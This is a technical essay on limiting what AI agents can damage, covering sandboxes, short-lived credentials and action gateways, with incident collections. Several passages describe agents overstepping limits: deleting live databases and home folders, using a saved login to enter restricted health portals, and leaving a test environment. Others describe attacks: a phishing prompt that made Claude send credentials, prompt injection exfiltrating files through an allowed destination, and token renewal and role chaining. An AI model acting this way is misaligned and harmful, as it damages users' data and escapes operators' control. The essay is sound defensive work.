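IMDA treats the difference between reading and writing as one of the main limits on what an agent can do. Read-only access stops an agent from changing data, such as by deleting a booking, but the agent can still disclose what it reads. Disclosure can't be undone. Zhong and colleagues write that "a leaked credential cannot be unread". Read-only access therefore shouldn't always be graded as disposable.

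A leaked credential is one of the less serious leaks because the company can revoke it to prevent later use and check its logs for earlier use. A leaked payment key, for example, might be recoverable if the company detects the leak and revokes the key before anyone uses it. Nobody can revoke a customer's home address or medical history, so leaking either does lasting damage.

An agent that can read data can also leak it if it has an outlet, such as an email account or an unrestricted internet connection. Wang and colleagues mention coding agents that published internal screenshots in public repositories under employees' accounts. The operator should therefore grade each readable entry in the inventory together with every listed outlet. An agent that can read the customer list is much less of a worry if it can report only to an employee who already has access to that list. The company that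 runs the model also receives whatever the agent reads, so the operator should check that its contracts and privacy rules permit this.

Access can cause trouble even without a public leak. Wang and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an OpenAI agent got into official health portals, including one for Medicare statistics, and prompted a government investigation in September 2026. When they rebuilt the incident, five models used a login saved in the browser to enter the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, compared with none of the 30 control sessions.

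Disclosures are also hard to notice, since the original data stays where it was. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, the person affected remained unaware in 8% of the cases where the reports gave this information. Security researchers reported these cases, which typically involved silently leaked credentials. The true share is probably higher, because a study of public reports can't include leaks that nobody discovered.

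### What collections of incidents show

Five groups have collected reports of damage by agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates harm that real people or organisations suffered from attacks that researchers only demonstrated. The collections differ in what they count, and three of the five groups have their own product or design to promote.

| Collection | How the compilers gathered cases | Damage they report | Their interest |
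|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | AI agents searched the web and compared 253 incidents with detailed sources; 72 of the 199 eligible incidents caused real harm | Among the 72: data loss in 32, disclosure in 10, breaches of containment in 10 | University researchers |
| Zhong and colleagues | 290 public reports about files, mostly from GitHub; an AI agent labelled them and the researchers reviewed its work | Overwriting or other changes in 44%, deletion in 39%, leaks of secrets in 17% | They propose their own open-source file system as a remedy |
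| Al Hasan and Biswas | Language models filtered 16,586 GitHub issues about coding tools; human reviewers confirmed 547 failures | System degradation in 411, data loss in 170, security breaches in 101, with overlaps | University researchers |
| Kumar and colleagues | Searches of 17 kinds of source gave 602 candidates; merging duplicates left 487 records | Real harm in 184 records, 87 of them failures without an attacker | Their employer sells agent-security products |
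| Halamish and Tokarev | A Claude model sorted 7,246 records before a manual review; 344 cases remained | Deletion in 65, disruption in 30, silent data errors in 23, exposure in 22, financial harm in 19 | Their employer, Cyera, sells a product for this risk |

*The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) is part of a series promoting the launch of Cyera's product Agent Guardian, so Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject. The main categories in its collection of incidents add up to 218 cases, which matches neither the 344 verified cases nor the 188 that Cyera says involved no attacker. The collection lists three separate incidents with bills of exactly $47,000, which may be one story counted more than once. It also states that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Railway later recovered it. The collection is useful for finding examples of what can go wrong, but its totals are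 weak evidence.

Deletion and overwriting are common in these collections. That fits the access coding agents have, but it also reflects which failures get reported. People who use coding tools often describe failures publicly on GitHub, and a missing folder is easy to notice. A company that refunds the wrong customer has little reason to tell anyone. Halamish and Tokarev argue that leaks in particular go unreported, which is plausible even though their employer benefits from that view. Low counts of reported billing errors or leaks are therefore no reason to lower the grade of an agent that could cause them.

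The collections also show that serious damage often happens without an attacker. Of the 72 incidents with real harm that Wang and colleagues found, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products were prompt injection, so security research alone would give a very different impression of what goes wrong. The most common cause of real harm was the agent acting on the wrong environment, file, recipient or amount. The next most common was the agent taking a high-impact action without the confirmation or limit that a human process would normally include. Grading should therefore start with the damage an agent could do by mistake, then add what an attacker could make it do.

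None of these collections gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agent runs ended without harm. Wang and colleagues found 63 eligible incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026, but wider use of agents could explain much of the rise. The share of incidents with real harm also depends on which publishers a collection includes. Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 24% of the registry's cases where a generative AI agent acted. Leaving out the ten largest sources raised this to 40%, because some of them mainly report vulnerabilities that nobody has yet exploited.

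There is even less evidence on reversibility. Kumar and colleagues couldn't analyse it because their sources contained too little information. In the study of file misuse, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, but the share in everyday use may be lower, because someone who restores a file in ten seconds is unlikely to report it publicly. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of their 547 failures as high or critical. Their top level is for immediate, irreversible harm, but it includes the $2,400 cloud bill, which built up over six months and which many companies could easily afford.

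Initial reports can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records, usually to fix a number, a date or a model's name. Another two conflicted with their sources. In one of these, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and found human error. An operator can learn more about whether a particular deletion is reversible by spending an afternoon restoring a backup than by consulting any of these collections.

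## Testing whether a sandbox is really disposable

If an agent can reach only things that the operator can destroy without loss, checking its actions protects nothing. Suppose a coding agent works on a copy of public code inside a container, an isolated environment that starts in seconds and shares the core of the host computer's operating system. It runs 300 commands in an afternoon, and one of them deletes the whole project. The operator destroys the container and builds a new one from the same saved definition, which takes a few minutes. The operator loses only the work the agent hadn't yet handed over.

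A gateway would have created more work than it saved. If a person took ten seconds to check each command, the checks would take 50 minutes. Automatic checks are much faster, but someone has to write rules for every command a coding agent might need, and a rule that is slightly too strict blocks legitimate work. Anthropic publishes a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run without anyone approving each action.

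Destroying the container doesn't reverse the model provider's fees, which can grow quickly if the agent gets stuck in a loop. But a budget at the provider or in a model gateway can cap these fees, so they aren't a reason to build an action gateway.

### What makes a sandbox disposable

Direct access is enough only if the sandbox contains no valuable data, has no credential that works outside it, has limited egress, shares no state with production, and releases its results only for review. Each condition can fail in ways that are easy to miss.

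The test should consider the harm from leaks as well as losses. A copy of a customer database is easy to replace but harmful to leak, so the sandbox should use invented customers instead. Private source code is a borderline case because losing a copy does no harm, but a leak may be tolerable or very damaging, depending on the company. The agent's own output also becomes more valuable as it works. If the agent works for six hours without handing anything over, all of that work exists only in the sandbox.

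An agent can deliver its work without holding credentials for outside services. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers instead of the user's computer, the sandbox contains only a limited credential for a proxy, a program that relays the agent's requests to GitHub. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the proxy checks that the agent is pushing only to the session's assigned branch, then attaches the real GitHub token. Anthropic's *How we approach security* adds that these environments shut down automatically when the session ends. The proxy is in effect a small action gateway for a single service, so an operator can leave everything inside the sandbox unchecked and still control what the agent does through that service.

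File and egress limits depend on each other. Anthropic points out that an agent with unrestricted network access can send out any sensitive file it can read, while an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Yet NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists missing egress controls among four recurring failures that its security team found over six months of assessing agents.

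Shared state is anything that both the sandbox and the live system use, such as a database, file store or job queue. It can also connect one sandbox to the next. Many agents save notes for later sessions, and Anthropic warns that a prompt injection in those notes comes back every time the agent starts. If the notes are in a folder outside the container, rebuilding the container doesn't remove them. A disposable sandbox has to start from a clean copy, or from notes that someone has checked.

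Finally, the agent's work has to leave the sandbox to be useful. Code usually leaves as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can read before merging it into the main version. The reviewer should check files that run automatically, such as build scripts and tool settings, especially carefully, and should read the change before opening the project on a laptop that holds credentials. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers and users reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code to Anthropic, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In one, Claude Code loaded a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic now delays this until the user has answered, but other tools may have similar flaws.

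### Why a local agent isn't in a disposable sandbox

An agent running on a developer's own laptop is not necessarily safer than one on a company server, even though production is somewhere else. The laptop may hold keys to production, along with personal files and a browser logged in to email and the bank. The developer can replace the laptop in a day but may not be able to replace everything stored on it.

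Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook the user's home folder for a temporary backup and wiped it. Watching the screen is little protection against this kind of mistake because an agent can delete files so quickly. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

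Turning on a coding tool's built-in sandbox helps, but it doesn't make the laptop disposable. By default, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can change files only in the project folder, but according to Anthropic's documentation, it can read the entire computer except for certain blocked folders. The sandbox covers only the commands the agent runs. According to Anthropic, the agent's separate tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, so the file-reading tool may still be able to open a folder that the sandbox blocks. MCP servers on the same computer run with the user's full access. University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* describes assuming that the built-in sandbox restricts everything as the most common mistake.

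To restrict the tools and MCP servers too, the user can run all of Claude Code inside a container or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Companies can also move agents off laptops. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* proposes giving each user a virtual machine in a managed environment, with outbound connections blocked by default. NVIDIA still wants a person to approve every action that changes something, which makes sense if people keep these machines for months. By then the machines will hold so many logins and so much unfinished work that they will be no more disposable than the laptops they replaced.

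### What Anthropic's three designs expose and cost

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it isolates agents in three of its products. The chat service claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code restricts commands using the operating system of the developer's computer. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer.

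| Design | What the agent's code can damage | Main costs | Does destroying the sandbox undo the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary server container (claude.ai) | Files from the current session | A wait while the container starts; no access to the user's own files; no lasting workspace | Yes |
| Operating-system sandbox (Claude Code) | The project folder | Very little delay, but users must understand commands to judge requests for exceptions | No, because the project folder is the developer's working copy |
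| Virtual machine (Claude Cowork) | Any folder the user shares with it | A wait while a whole virtual machine starts; the company's security software can't see inside | No, because the shared folder contains the original files |

The entries in the last column don't depend on how strong the isolation is. Cowork's virtual machine strongly isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, but if the user shares a folder of contracts and the agent overwrites them, deleting the virtual machine won't bring them back. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, which would prevent this loss. It can also allow changes but block deletions, which might not, because the agent could still overwrite the files.

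The temporary container is the only one of the three that is disposable by default, and Anthropic acknowledges that it also restricts Claude the most. For example, it suits drawing a chart from an uploaded spreadsheet, but not reorganising a folder on the user's computer. In any of the three products, connectors can give an agent access to outside services, and destroying the sandbox does not undo what the agent did there.

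Claude Code originally had no sandbox. It could read files freely but asked permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Within weeks, users were getting so many requests that they paid less attention to each one. Anthropic then added a sandbox, in which the agent can work on the project without asking but has no network access by default. In Anthropic's internal use, this reduced permission prompts by 84%.

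That figure is good evidence that a sandbox makes an agent less tiresome to use, but weaker evidence about safety, because it measures interruptions rather than accidents. Developers may read 8 prompts more carefully than 50, but they may also approve them out of habit. The benefit also depends on what the sandbox contains. If a project folder includes a production password and the developer has allowed connections to the production server, removing prompts only makes it easier for the agent to do damage.

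Cowork's users are less likely to understand commands, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their judgement. At first, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. This was secure, but if the machine failed to start, the product stopped working. Anthropic moved the program that runs the agent out of the machine, so that it can help the user fix the problem, and now only code runs inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some of them have to work with other programs on the computer. Each company's administrators decide which of those servers to allow.

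Isolation also kept companies' security teams from seeing what the agent was doing. Their monitoring software could detect only that a virtual machine was running. Administrators can now collect logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. The lack of live monitoring hardly matters for a container with invented data, but it could delay the discovery of a leak from a virtual machine with a folder of client contracts.

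### How data can leave by a permitted route

In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tested whether an employee could be tricked into making Claude Code leak credentials. The researcher emailed the employee a prompt to paste into the agent, disguised as an ordinary request from a colleague. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

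The result shows that the model can't be the last safeguard, but all 25 runs used one prompt, so it doesn't mean that 96% of such attacks would work. The agent's legitimate user gave the instruction, so Anthropic's safeguards had nothing suspicious to detect, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. Only the environment could have prevented the leak, either by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or by blocking the connection. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* also concludes that these limits have to work even when a request appears to be authorised.

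After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. The company added distinctive text to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Blocking unapproved destinations doesn't always keep data from leaving a sandbox. Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's own service, so its network filter allowed that address. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files from the folder to an attacker's account on the same service. The filter checked only the destination address, so it let the upload through. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly", even though the data got out.

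Anthropic had treated the list as places the agent could talk to. It now treats each entry as a grant of capability, because allowing a destination allows every function available there, for any account the agent can use. To fix this, it added a filter that accepts requests to its service only if they carry the credential issued for that session. The incident also shows that Anthropic overpromised when it launched Claude Code's sandbox and wrote that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". Its current documentation warns that any sandbox with network access can leak whatever the agent can read.

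An operator can test a sandbox by listing what each permitted destination lets the agent do. The list might include uploading to a code-hosting site. It might also show that a payment service uses the same address for test and real payments, so only the key determines which kind the agent makes. If the agent's own program runs in the sandbox, it needs a connection to the model provider, which also belongs on the list. If a destination allows too much, the operator can provide a narrower one, such as a read-only copy of the software packages the agent needs.

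Anthropic found that the widely used isolation software in its products held up, but the filter it had written itself failed. This is a reason to choose established tools over home-made ones, but even specialists can get isolation wrong. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models after one gained limited internet access from a test environment on 20 September. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* dates the restart to 1 October. Most companies' agents are much less capable than an unreleased research model and have less reason to look for a way out. Still, an escape does far less harm if the sandbox contains no valuable data or working credentials.

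### When a production database took the place of a test one

In July 2026 an agent wiped a live database without any sandbox escape. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* reproduces the start of the developer's Reddit post about it. The developer had built a personal website with the help of AI models and had heard a lot about Claude Code. The developer writes that the agent wiped the entire database within ten minutes, and that weaker models had worked on the same project but "never wiped my database".

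Antipov (2026) explains in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that the developer was reworking pages that compare software tools. They connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and fix problems on its own. The agent used a program called Prisma to find how the database's structure differed from what the code expected. Prisma needed a second, disposable database for this, but the agent gave it the address of the live one.

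*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains why that was enough to destroy the data. Older versions of Prisma emptied a disposable database, then replayed every past change to the structure in it to calculate what the real database should look like. Prisma normally created the disposable database itself, but hosting companies often don't allow that, and in those cases the user had to supply an address. Prisma didn't ask for confirmation before wiping the database at that address because wiping it was a normal part of every run.

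The reset affected all 22 of the site's tables. Antipov reports that the losses included nearly 130 entries about tools, along with users and their reviews. Two tables disappeared completely because the old change records that Prisma replayed had never included them. After a few minutes, the agent stopped and told the developer what it had done. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other copies.

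The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 28 July. One report in the database gives early August, which can't be right because Antipov and Madden had both written about the incident by 30 July.

Madden works for Prisma and calls data losses like this "tool failures" rather than agent failures. The article promotes a new version of Prisma that doesn't use a scratch database, so Madden has a commercial reason to prefer that explanation. The explanation is still reasonable, though incomplete, because a program that erases whatever is at an address without checking it first will eventually erase the wrong thing. Madden also concedes that no tool can stop an agent with the production credentials from connecting directly and running whatever commands it chooses.

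Antipov puts more weight on the access, and the case supports that view. The agent wrongly treated a live database as disposable, which it could do only because it had the live address. If it had known only the address of a test copy, the same command would have erased some invented entries. A separate test database would have been enough to prevent this without a gateway, with the developer reading the finished changes before applying them to the live database.

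The developer's remark about weaker models doesn't show that they were safer, because they may never have had direct access to the live database or a reason to run that command. Likewise, a sandbox that has run a hundred sessions without incident may still contain the address of a production system that no agent has used yet.

### Testing two containers

The hypothetical ticket company wants an agent to fix a bug in its seat map, a program whose code is already public. A developer prepares two containers. In both, the agent's program runs outside the container, and its only tool runs commands inside it. When the agent finishes, a separate process collects the changed code and opens a pull request.

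Container A has its own database of invented bookings. Container B had one too, but the bug appeared only with certain real bookings, so the developer replaced the database address with the production database's. That address includes a username and password, and the developer changed the network rules to allow the connection.

A single failure means that the container isn't disposable.

| Condition | How to test it | Container A | Container B |
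|---|---|---|---|
| No valuable data inside | List everything the agent can open, and ask what would happen if someone deleted or published it | Pass: public code and invented bookings | Fail: live bookings and customers' details |
| No credential that works outside | Find every system that accepts each credential | Pass: the password opens only the container's own database | Fail: the password opens the production database |
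| Limited egress | Try a destination that should be blocked, and list what each permitted one allows | Pass: only a read-only store of software packages | Fail: the production database accepts changes and deletions |
| No shared state with production | Open a database connection from the container, and have a colleague check whether it appears in production's list of connections | Pass: it doesn't appear | Fail: it appears |
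| Review of whatever leaves | Follow each kind of change from the container to the live system | Pass: a colleague reads the pull request before merging it | Fail: a colleague reads the pull request, but database commands take effect at once |

The test for shared state should only open a connection, because running the project's own tests in container B could wipe live bookings. This happened to the live records in the replication of the Replit incident.

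One changed address makes container B fail every condition, including review. A command that deletes bookings never becomes part of a pull request, and nobody sees it before it runs. Container B's pull requests go through the same process as container A's, so a diagram of how code reaches the live site would look the same for both.

Another useful test is to destroy each container and time the rebuild. If the rebuild takes a day, or a colleague complains that something is missing, the container was less disposable than it seemed. A quick rebuild is only weak evidence that a container is disposable, because rebuilding container B wouldn't restore the live database behind it.

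The agent can run freely in container A. For container B, the developer should find out what is unusual about the bookings that trigger the bug. If the bug appears when two people book adjacent seats at the same moment, the developer can invent two such bookings and go back to a separate database. The developer should also change the production password, remove the network rule, and then repeat the whole test on container B, since the address may also appear in a second settings file.

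Some tasks can't meet these conditions. An agent that answers customers' questions about their bookings has to read real bookings, which invented data can't replace. Because those bookings are outside its sandbox, the damage it can do there depends on what its credential permits and how long the credential lasts.

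## What short-lived, narrow credentials do and do not limit

An agent that answers questions about live bookings needs access to them, and without a gateway it must hold the credential itself. The usual advice is to make such credentials short-lived and narrow. A short lifetime mostly limits what a thief can do with a copied credential, while a narrow scope also limits what the agent itself can do. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), an article from a company that sells login and permission services, describes confusing the two as a common mistake.

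### How a system issues a temporary credential

First, the environment where the agent runs proves its identity to an issuer. It can do this with a secret key, or with a short-lived token showing that it runs on the company's own infrastructure, which avoids storing a permanent key there (Darinor, 2026, *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*). The issuer then returns a token with a scope and an expiry time, which the target system checks when the agent uses the token.

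On Amazon's cloud, the operator starts by creating a role, a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. AWS's *AssumeRole* documentation explains that each role has a trust policy, which determines who can use it, and a permissions policy, which determines what they can do with it. AWS gives a trusted program temporary keys that last an hour by default. The program can request any duration from 15 minutes up to the role's maximum, which the administrator sets at between 1 and 12 hours.

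The program can also send a session policy with its request, and the temporary keys then permit only what both the role and the session policy allow. If the role permits reading and deleting files, and the session policy permits reading and creating them, the agent can only read them. One role can therefore serve many tasks, each with its own session policy.

GitHub has a similar system for apps, which an organisation installs on chosen repositories with chosen permissions. A program signs a request with the app's private key, and GitHub returns a token that expires after one hour. According to GitHub's documentation, the request can limit the token to certain permissions and to a list of up to 500 repositories. The response includes the token's permissions and expiry time, so the program can check them before giving the token to an agent.

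Narrowing the token is optional with both providers. A GitHub request that lists no repositories or permissions produces a token for everything the app can access, and an AWS request without a session policy gives the role's full permissions. An operator who accepts these defaults may get a short-lived but very broad credential.

### Why a 15-minute token barely limits the agent

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential works. If the cloud credentials in Anthropic's phishing exercise had lasted 15 minutes, an attacker who found them an hour later couldn't have used them. An attacker with a program ready to use them immediately would still have had several minutes, which may be enough to copy a database.

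Expiry also disables copies that people have forgotten. If the token the PocketOS agent found had expired an hour after Crane created it, the agent couldn't have deleted anything with it. Short lifetimes can therefore help prevent an agent from using credentials it finds, but they help much less with credentials an operator gives it.

Most tokens work for anyone who has a copy. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post about agent identity, notes that a standard called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession can prevent many token thefts from succeeding. It requires the sender to prove possession of a matching private key, so a stolen token is useless by itself. But if the key is in the same sandbox as the token, a thief may be able to copy both, and the agent can still use both.

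An agent making ten calls a second can make 9,000 calls (10 × 60 × 15) before a 15-minute token expires, and 3,000 before a five-minute token expires. A single call may be enough to do serious damage, as when one request deleted PocketOS's database.

Suppose the ticket company gives its refund agent a token, and a typical order costs $80. The table shows the most the agent could refund in one run if it went badly wrong.

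| Limits on the token | Most the agent could refund |
|---|---|
| Expires after 15 minutes | 9,000 orders, or $720,000 |
| Expires after 5 minutes | 3,000 orders, or $240,000 |
| Expires after 15 minutes, with a quota of 20 refunds an hour | 20 orders, or $1,600 |
| Expires after 15 minutes, with a total cap of $500 | 6 orders, or $480 |
| Expires after 15 minutes and works for one order only | 1 order, or $80 |

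The billing service, or something else outside the agent's control, has to enforce the quota or cap, because an agent with a command line can bypass a limit in its refund tool. The limit should also apply to the agent's whole account, because a per-token limit resets whenever the agent gets a new token.

Some effects continue after the token expires. Zhou and Zhang point out that delayed operations can outlast the approval they depended on. For example, a server that an agent rented will keep running up charges, and an email it scheduled will still go out. Many databases check a password only when a connection opens, so an agent that connects just before its credential expires may be able to keep working for hours. For a similar reason, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends checking permissions on every request rather than only at start-up.

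### Narrowing the scope

A token's scope can be narrowed by operation, resource and environment. A narrow replacement for the ticket company's forgotten hosting token would allow changes only to the booking site's web addresses in staging.

A token that is narrow in one respect can still be dangerous. Read-only access to every customer record lets an agent leak all of them, and full access to a single database lets it delete that database. Even a token limited to staging can do harm if someone has copied real customer data there.

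On AWS, the permissions policy can restrict operations and resources. The operator can separate staging from production by putting them in different AWS accounts, because a role's temporary keys give access to resources in the account that owns the role. A GitHub token request can limit operations through permissions and resources through a repository list, but it has no environment setting, so the operator has to restrict deployments in the repository's settings.

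Many providers offer only broad permissions. In an example from Auth0, a support agent should issue only small goodwill refunds but has the `billing:write` permission because the billing service offers nothing narrower. When a user asks for a full refund of a $10,000 order, the agent issues it. The permission would also let the agent change any customer's payment method or cancel any subscription.

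Auth0 recommends checking each action against a policy before issuing a token for it. In its example, an agent with a $50 limit asks to refund $75, and the check rejects the request. But the check enforces the limit only if the token has the same limit or a trusted program makes the call. Otherwise, an agent that passed the check for a $40 refund and received a `billing:write` token could use it to refund $10,000. Auth0's design avoids this by having a separate program hold the credentials and make the calls, so that program is in effect an action gateway.

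When a provider offers only broad tokens, the simplest solution is often a separate account. For example, a Railway customer could keep its staging systems in a different account from production. Even the broadest token for the staging account couldn't delete the production database. A separate account can also have its own spending limit, if the provider supports one.

If the agent only needs to read data, the operator can give it a read-only copy. The ticket company could copy its bookings to another database every night, leaving out phone numbers and email addresses. The agent couldn't damage the live bookings, but its answers might be a day out of date, and it could still leak anything in the copy.

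Neither solution works for an agent that has to change live data through a provider that issues only broad tokens. In that case, a gateway can hold the broad token and accept only narrow requests.

### How a credential can exceed its apparent limits

Some credentials can be used to get others. On AWS, a program can use one role's temporary keys to take on a second role, if the policies of both roles allow it. The second role may have broader permissions. AWS calls this role chaining and limits each chained session to one hour (*Methods to assume a role*), but that limit doesn't prevent the program from starting another session. If two roles trust each other, an agent could switch between them every hour and never lose access.

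The agent's role should therefore have no permission to take on other roles. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents never change their own privileges, and that they pass access to other agents only with approval, or with an expiry time and a record of who granted what. Zhou and Zhang describe several proposed designs for tokens whose scope can only narrow when one agent passes them to another, but the operator still has to choose a suitable scope for the first token.

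Automatic renewal can make a short-lived token permanent in practice. GitHub's SDKs, for instance, generate a new token whenever the old one expires. This is convenient for ordinary programs, but it requires the app's private key, and an agent that can read the key can create tokens until someone revokes the key. Similarly, many cloud servers supply credentials at a local address, and an agent that can connect to it can keep getting credentials for as long as the server runs.

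A credential's real lifetime may differ from its configured one. fnox's *GitHub App*, the documentation for a tool that fetches credentials, lists a duration setting with a default of 15 minutes, but explains that the setting has no effect on the token, which always lasts about an hour. The operator can check the real lifetime by trying the token from inside the sandbox after it should have expired, with any renewal software running.

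Agents also often inherit all of a person's rights, as the agent that summarises a sales manager's meetings does. NIST reports that people commonly share their passwords with agents, or run agents under their own accounts on their own computers. This gives the agent too much access and makes its actions hard to distinguish from the person's. Darinor describes a malicious web page tricking an agent into exporting a customer list at 2 a.m., while the logs record only a permitted export by an employee.

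OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard published in January 2020, lets a single token name both the person and the agent acting for them. This makes the logs more useful, but it doesn't remove any of the person's rights, so the operator still has to narrow those separately.

Giving the agent its own account can create the opposite problem if many people use the agent. A support worker who isn't allowed to issue refunds might get one issued by asking an agent that is. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem. To prevent it, the agent should be able to take an action only if both it and the person asking are allowed to.

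### Where the standards stand

No finished standard sets how much access an agent should have. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a NIST project on the subject in February, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invited comments until 2 April. They asked, among other things, how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. They planned a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products. The project initially covers agents inside organisations, not those from untrusted outside sources, so it wouldn't help a gym decide what a stranger's booking agent may do.

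The OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry body that develops login standards, wrote in a March submission to NIST that current practice with AI often violates basic security principles. In an August post that drew on comments about the February paper, NIST similarly described shared passwords, permanent keys and overly broad access as old problems that agents make worse. NIST also pointed out that organisations can already issue narrow tokens that only one service accepts, without waiting for new standards.

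Newer standards aim to make permissions more specific. Rich Authorization Requests let a program ask for permission to do something as specific as refunding $2,000 to one customer for one order. Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, are meant to keep permissions narrow as agents pass work to each other. But the services that receive such tokens have to enforce the details. In their November survey, Zhou and Zhang found that two common agent protocols, MCP and Agent2Agent (which agents use to communicate with each other), still standardise only coarse scopes.

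In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. They cover how US agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). The guidelines apply to tokens in general, so they are more useful for preventing theft than for deciding what an agent should be allowed to do. In October, Booth (2026) continued NIST's series on agents with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

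*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to evidence such as a signature of its code and model, and checking that identity at every critical operation. This could detect an agent that an attacker had altered, but it wouldn't have stopped an unaltered agent from deleting the wrong database.

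### A sample specification for a coding agent

The ticket company wants an agent to fix bugs in the private code for its booking page. The agent needs to download the code from GitHub and push its changes. It runs in a sandbox whose only credential is a GitHub token. A launcher, the program that starts the sandbox, requests the token.

| Field | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | One agent session; the launcher records which developer started it | An investigator can tell the agent's actions from the developer's |
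| Issuer | GitHub, at the launcher's request | The app's private key stays outside the sandbox, so the agent can't create tokens |
| Operations | Read and write code; open pull requests | The task needs nothing else, such as changing the repository's settings |
| Resource | The booking-page repository | If the launcher leaves this out, the token covers every repository the app can access |
| Environment | Only branches whose names start with "agent/", which deploy only to staging | A rule in the repository has to enforce this, because the token can't |
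| Lifetime | One hour, or less if the task ends sooner | GitHub sets the hour; the launcher revokes the token when the agent finishes |
| Renewal | At most two more tokens, only from the launcher | A run can last three hours, and the agent can't extend it |
| Further credentials | None, including through staging | A staging service's settings could otherwise contain a key to production |
| Spending | $20 a day for automated jobs | The token can't buy anything, but each push may start jobs that cost money |

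The branch rule also stops the agent from merging its own pull request into the main version or overwriting a colleague's unfinished work on another branch. The company could set a quota on pushes too, but too many pushes would probably, at worst, create unwanted branches, and the spending limit already covers the jobs that pushes start.

The specification doesn't prevent every leak. The agent can read private code and connect to GitHub, so a prompt injection that included an attacker's GitHub token could make it upload the code to the attacker's account. Claude Cowork had the same weakness. The fix, similar to the one for Cowork, is a filter outside the sandbox that accepts GitHub requests only if they carry the session's own token.

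Before the first run, a developer should use the token to try pushing to the main branch, opening a second private repository, and downloading the code again after 61 minutes. GitHub should refuse all three requests. If the download succeeds, something is renewing the token, and the developer should find out whether the agent can use it too.

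## What a gateway adds, what it misses and what it costs

An operator sets a token's scope before the agent starts work, and the system that accepts the token applies that scope to each call separately. A gateway decides whether to allow an action at the time the agent requests it, so it can also use the exact arguments, the agent's earlier actions and, if necessary, a person's opinion.

### What a gateway can check that a token can't

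Companies that run software on Kubernetes usually keep several copies of each service running and scale it by changing the number of copies. Going from six copies to eight is routine, but going to zero switches the service off. Kubernetes' ordinary permissions treat both as the same operation, so an account that can do one can do the other. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a proposed design for securing agents on Kubernetes, points out that the harm lies in the argument, here the number of copies, and not in the tool's name. A gateway can check that number and block a request to scale to zero.

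A gateway can also limit a series of calls that are harmless one at a time. Suppose an agent keeps restarting a failing service when the real cause is a broken database behind it. Each restart makes the outage a little worse. Podala Narasimha proposes a circuit breaker, which blocks further changes and hands the problem to a person after several failed repairs of the same service, or if a change doesn't improve the readings that set off the alert. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they need no attacker. That fits the collected incidents, where most of the real harm involved no attacker.

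Errico wants gateways to use what has happened in the session to decide whether to allow some requests. A few actions, such as dropping a production database, are always forbidden. But a gateway that normally blocks deleting records might allow it when the user has asked the agent to "clean up my test data". If the context isn't enough to decide, as when an agent starts changing passwords outside the usual maintenance window, the gateway suspends the action until it has more information.

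When a request needs approval, Podala Narasimha's gateway shows an engineer the requester's identity, the agent's reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the changes. The preview comes from a dry run, in which the target system works out what a change would do without making it. The approval expires, and it covers only that tool with those arguments, so an agent with permission to restart one service can't use it to restart another. The gateway, not the agent, should write the message the engineer sees. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts so that people approved a different action from the one they saw.

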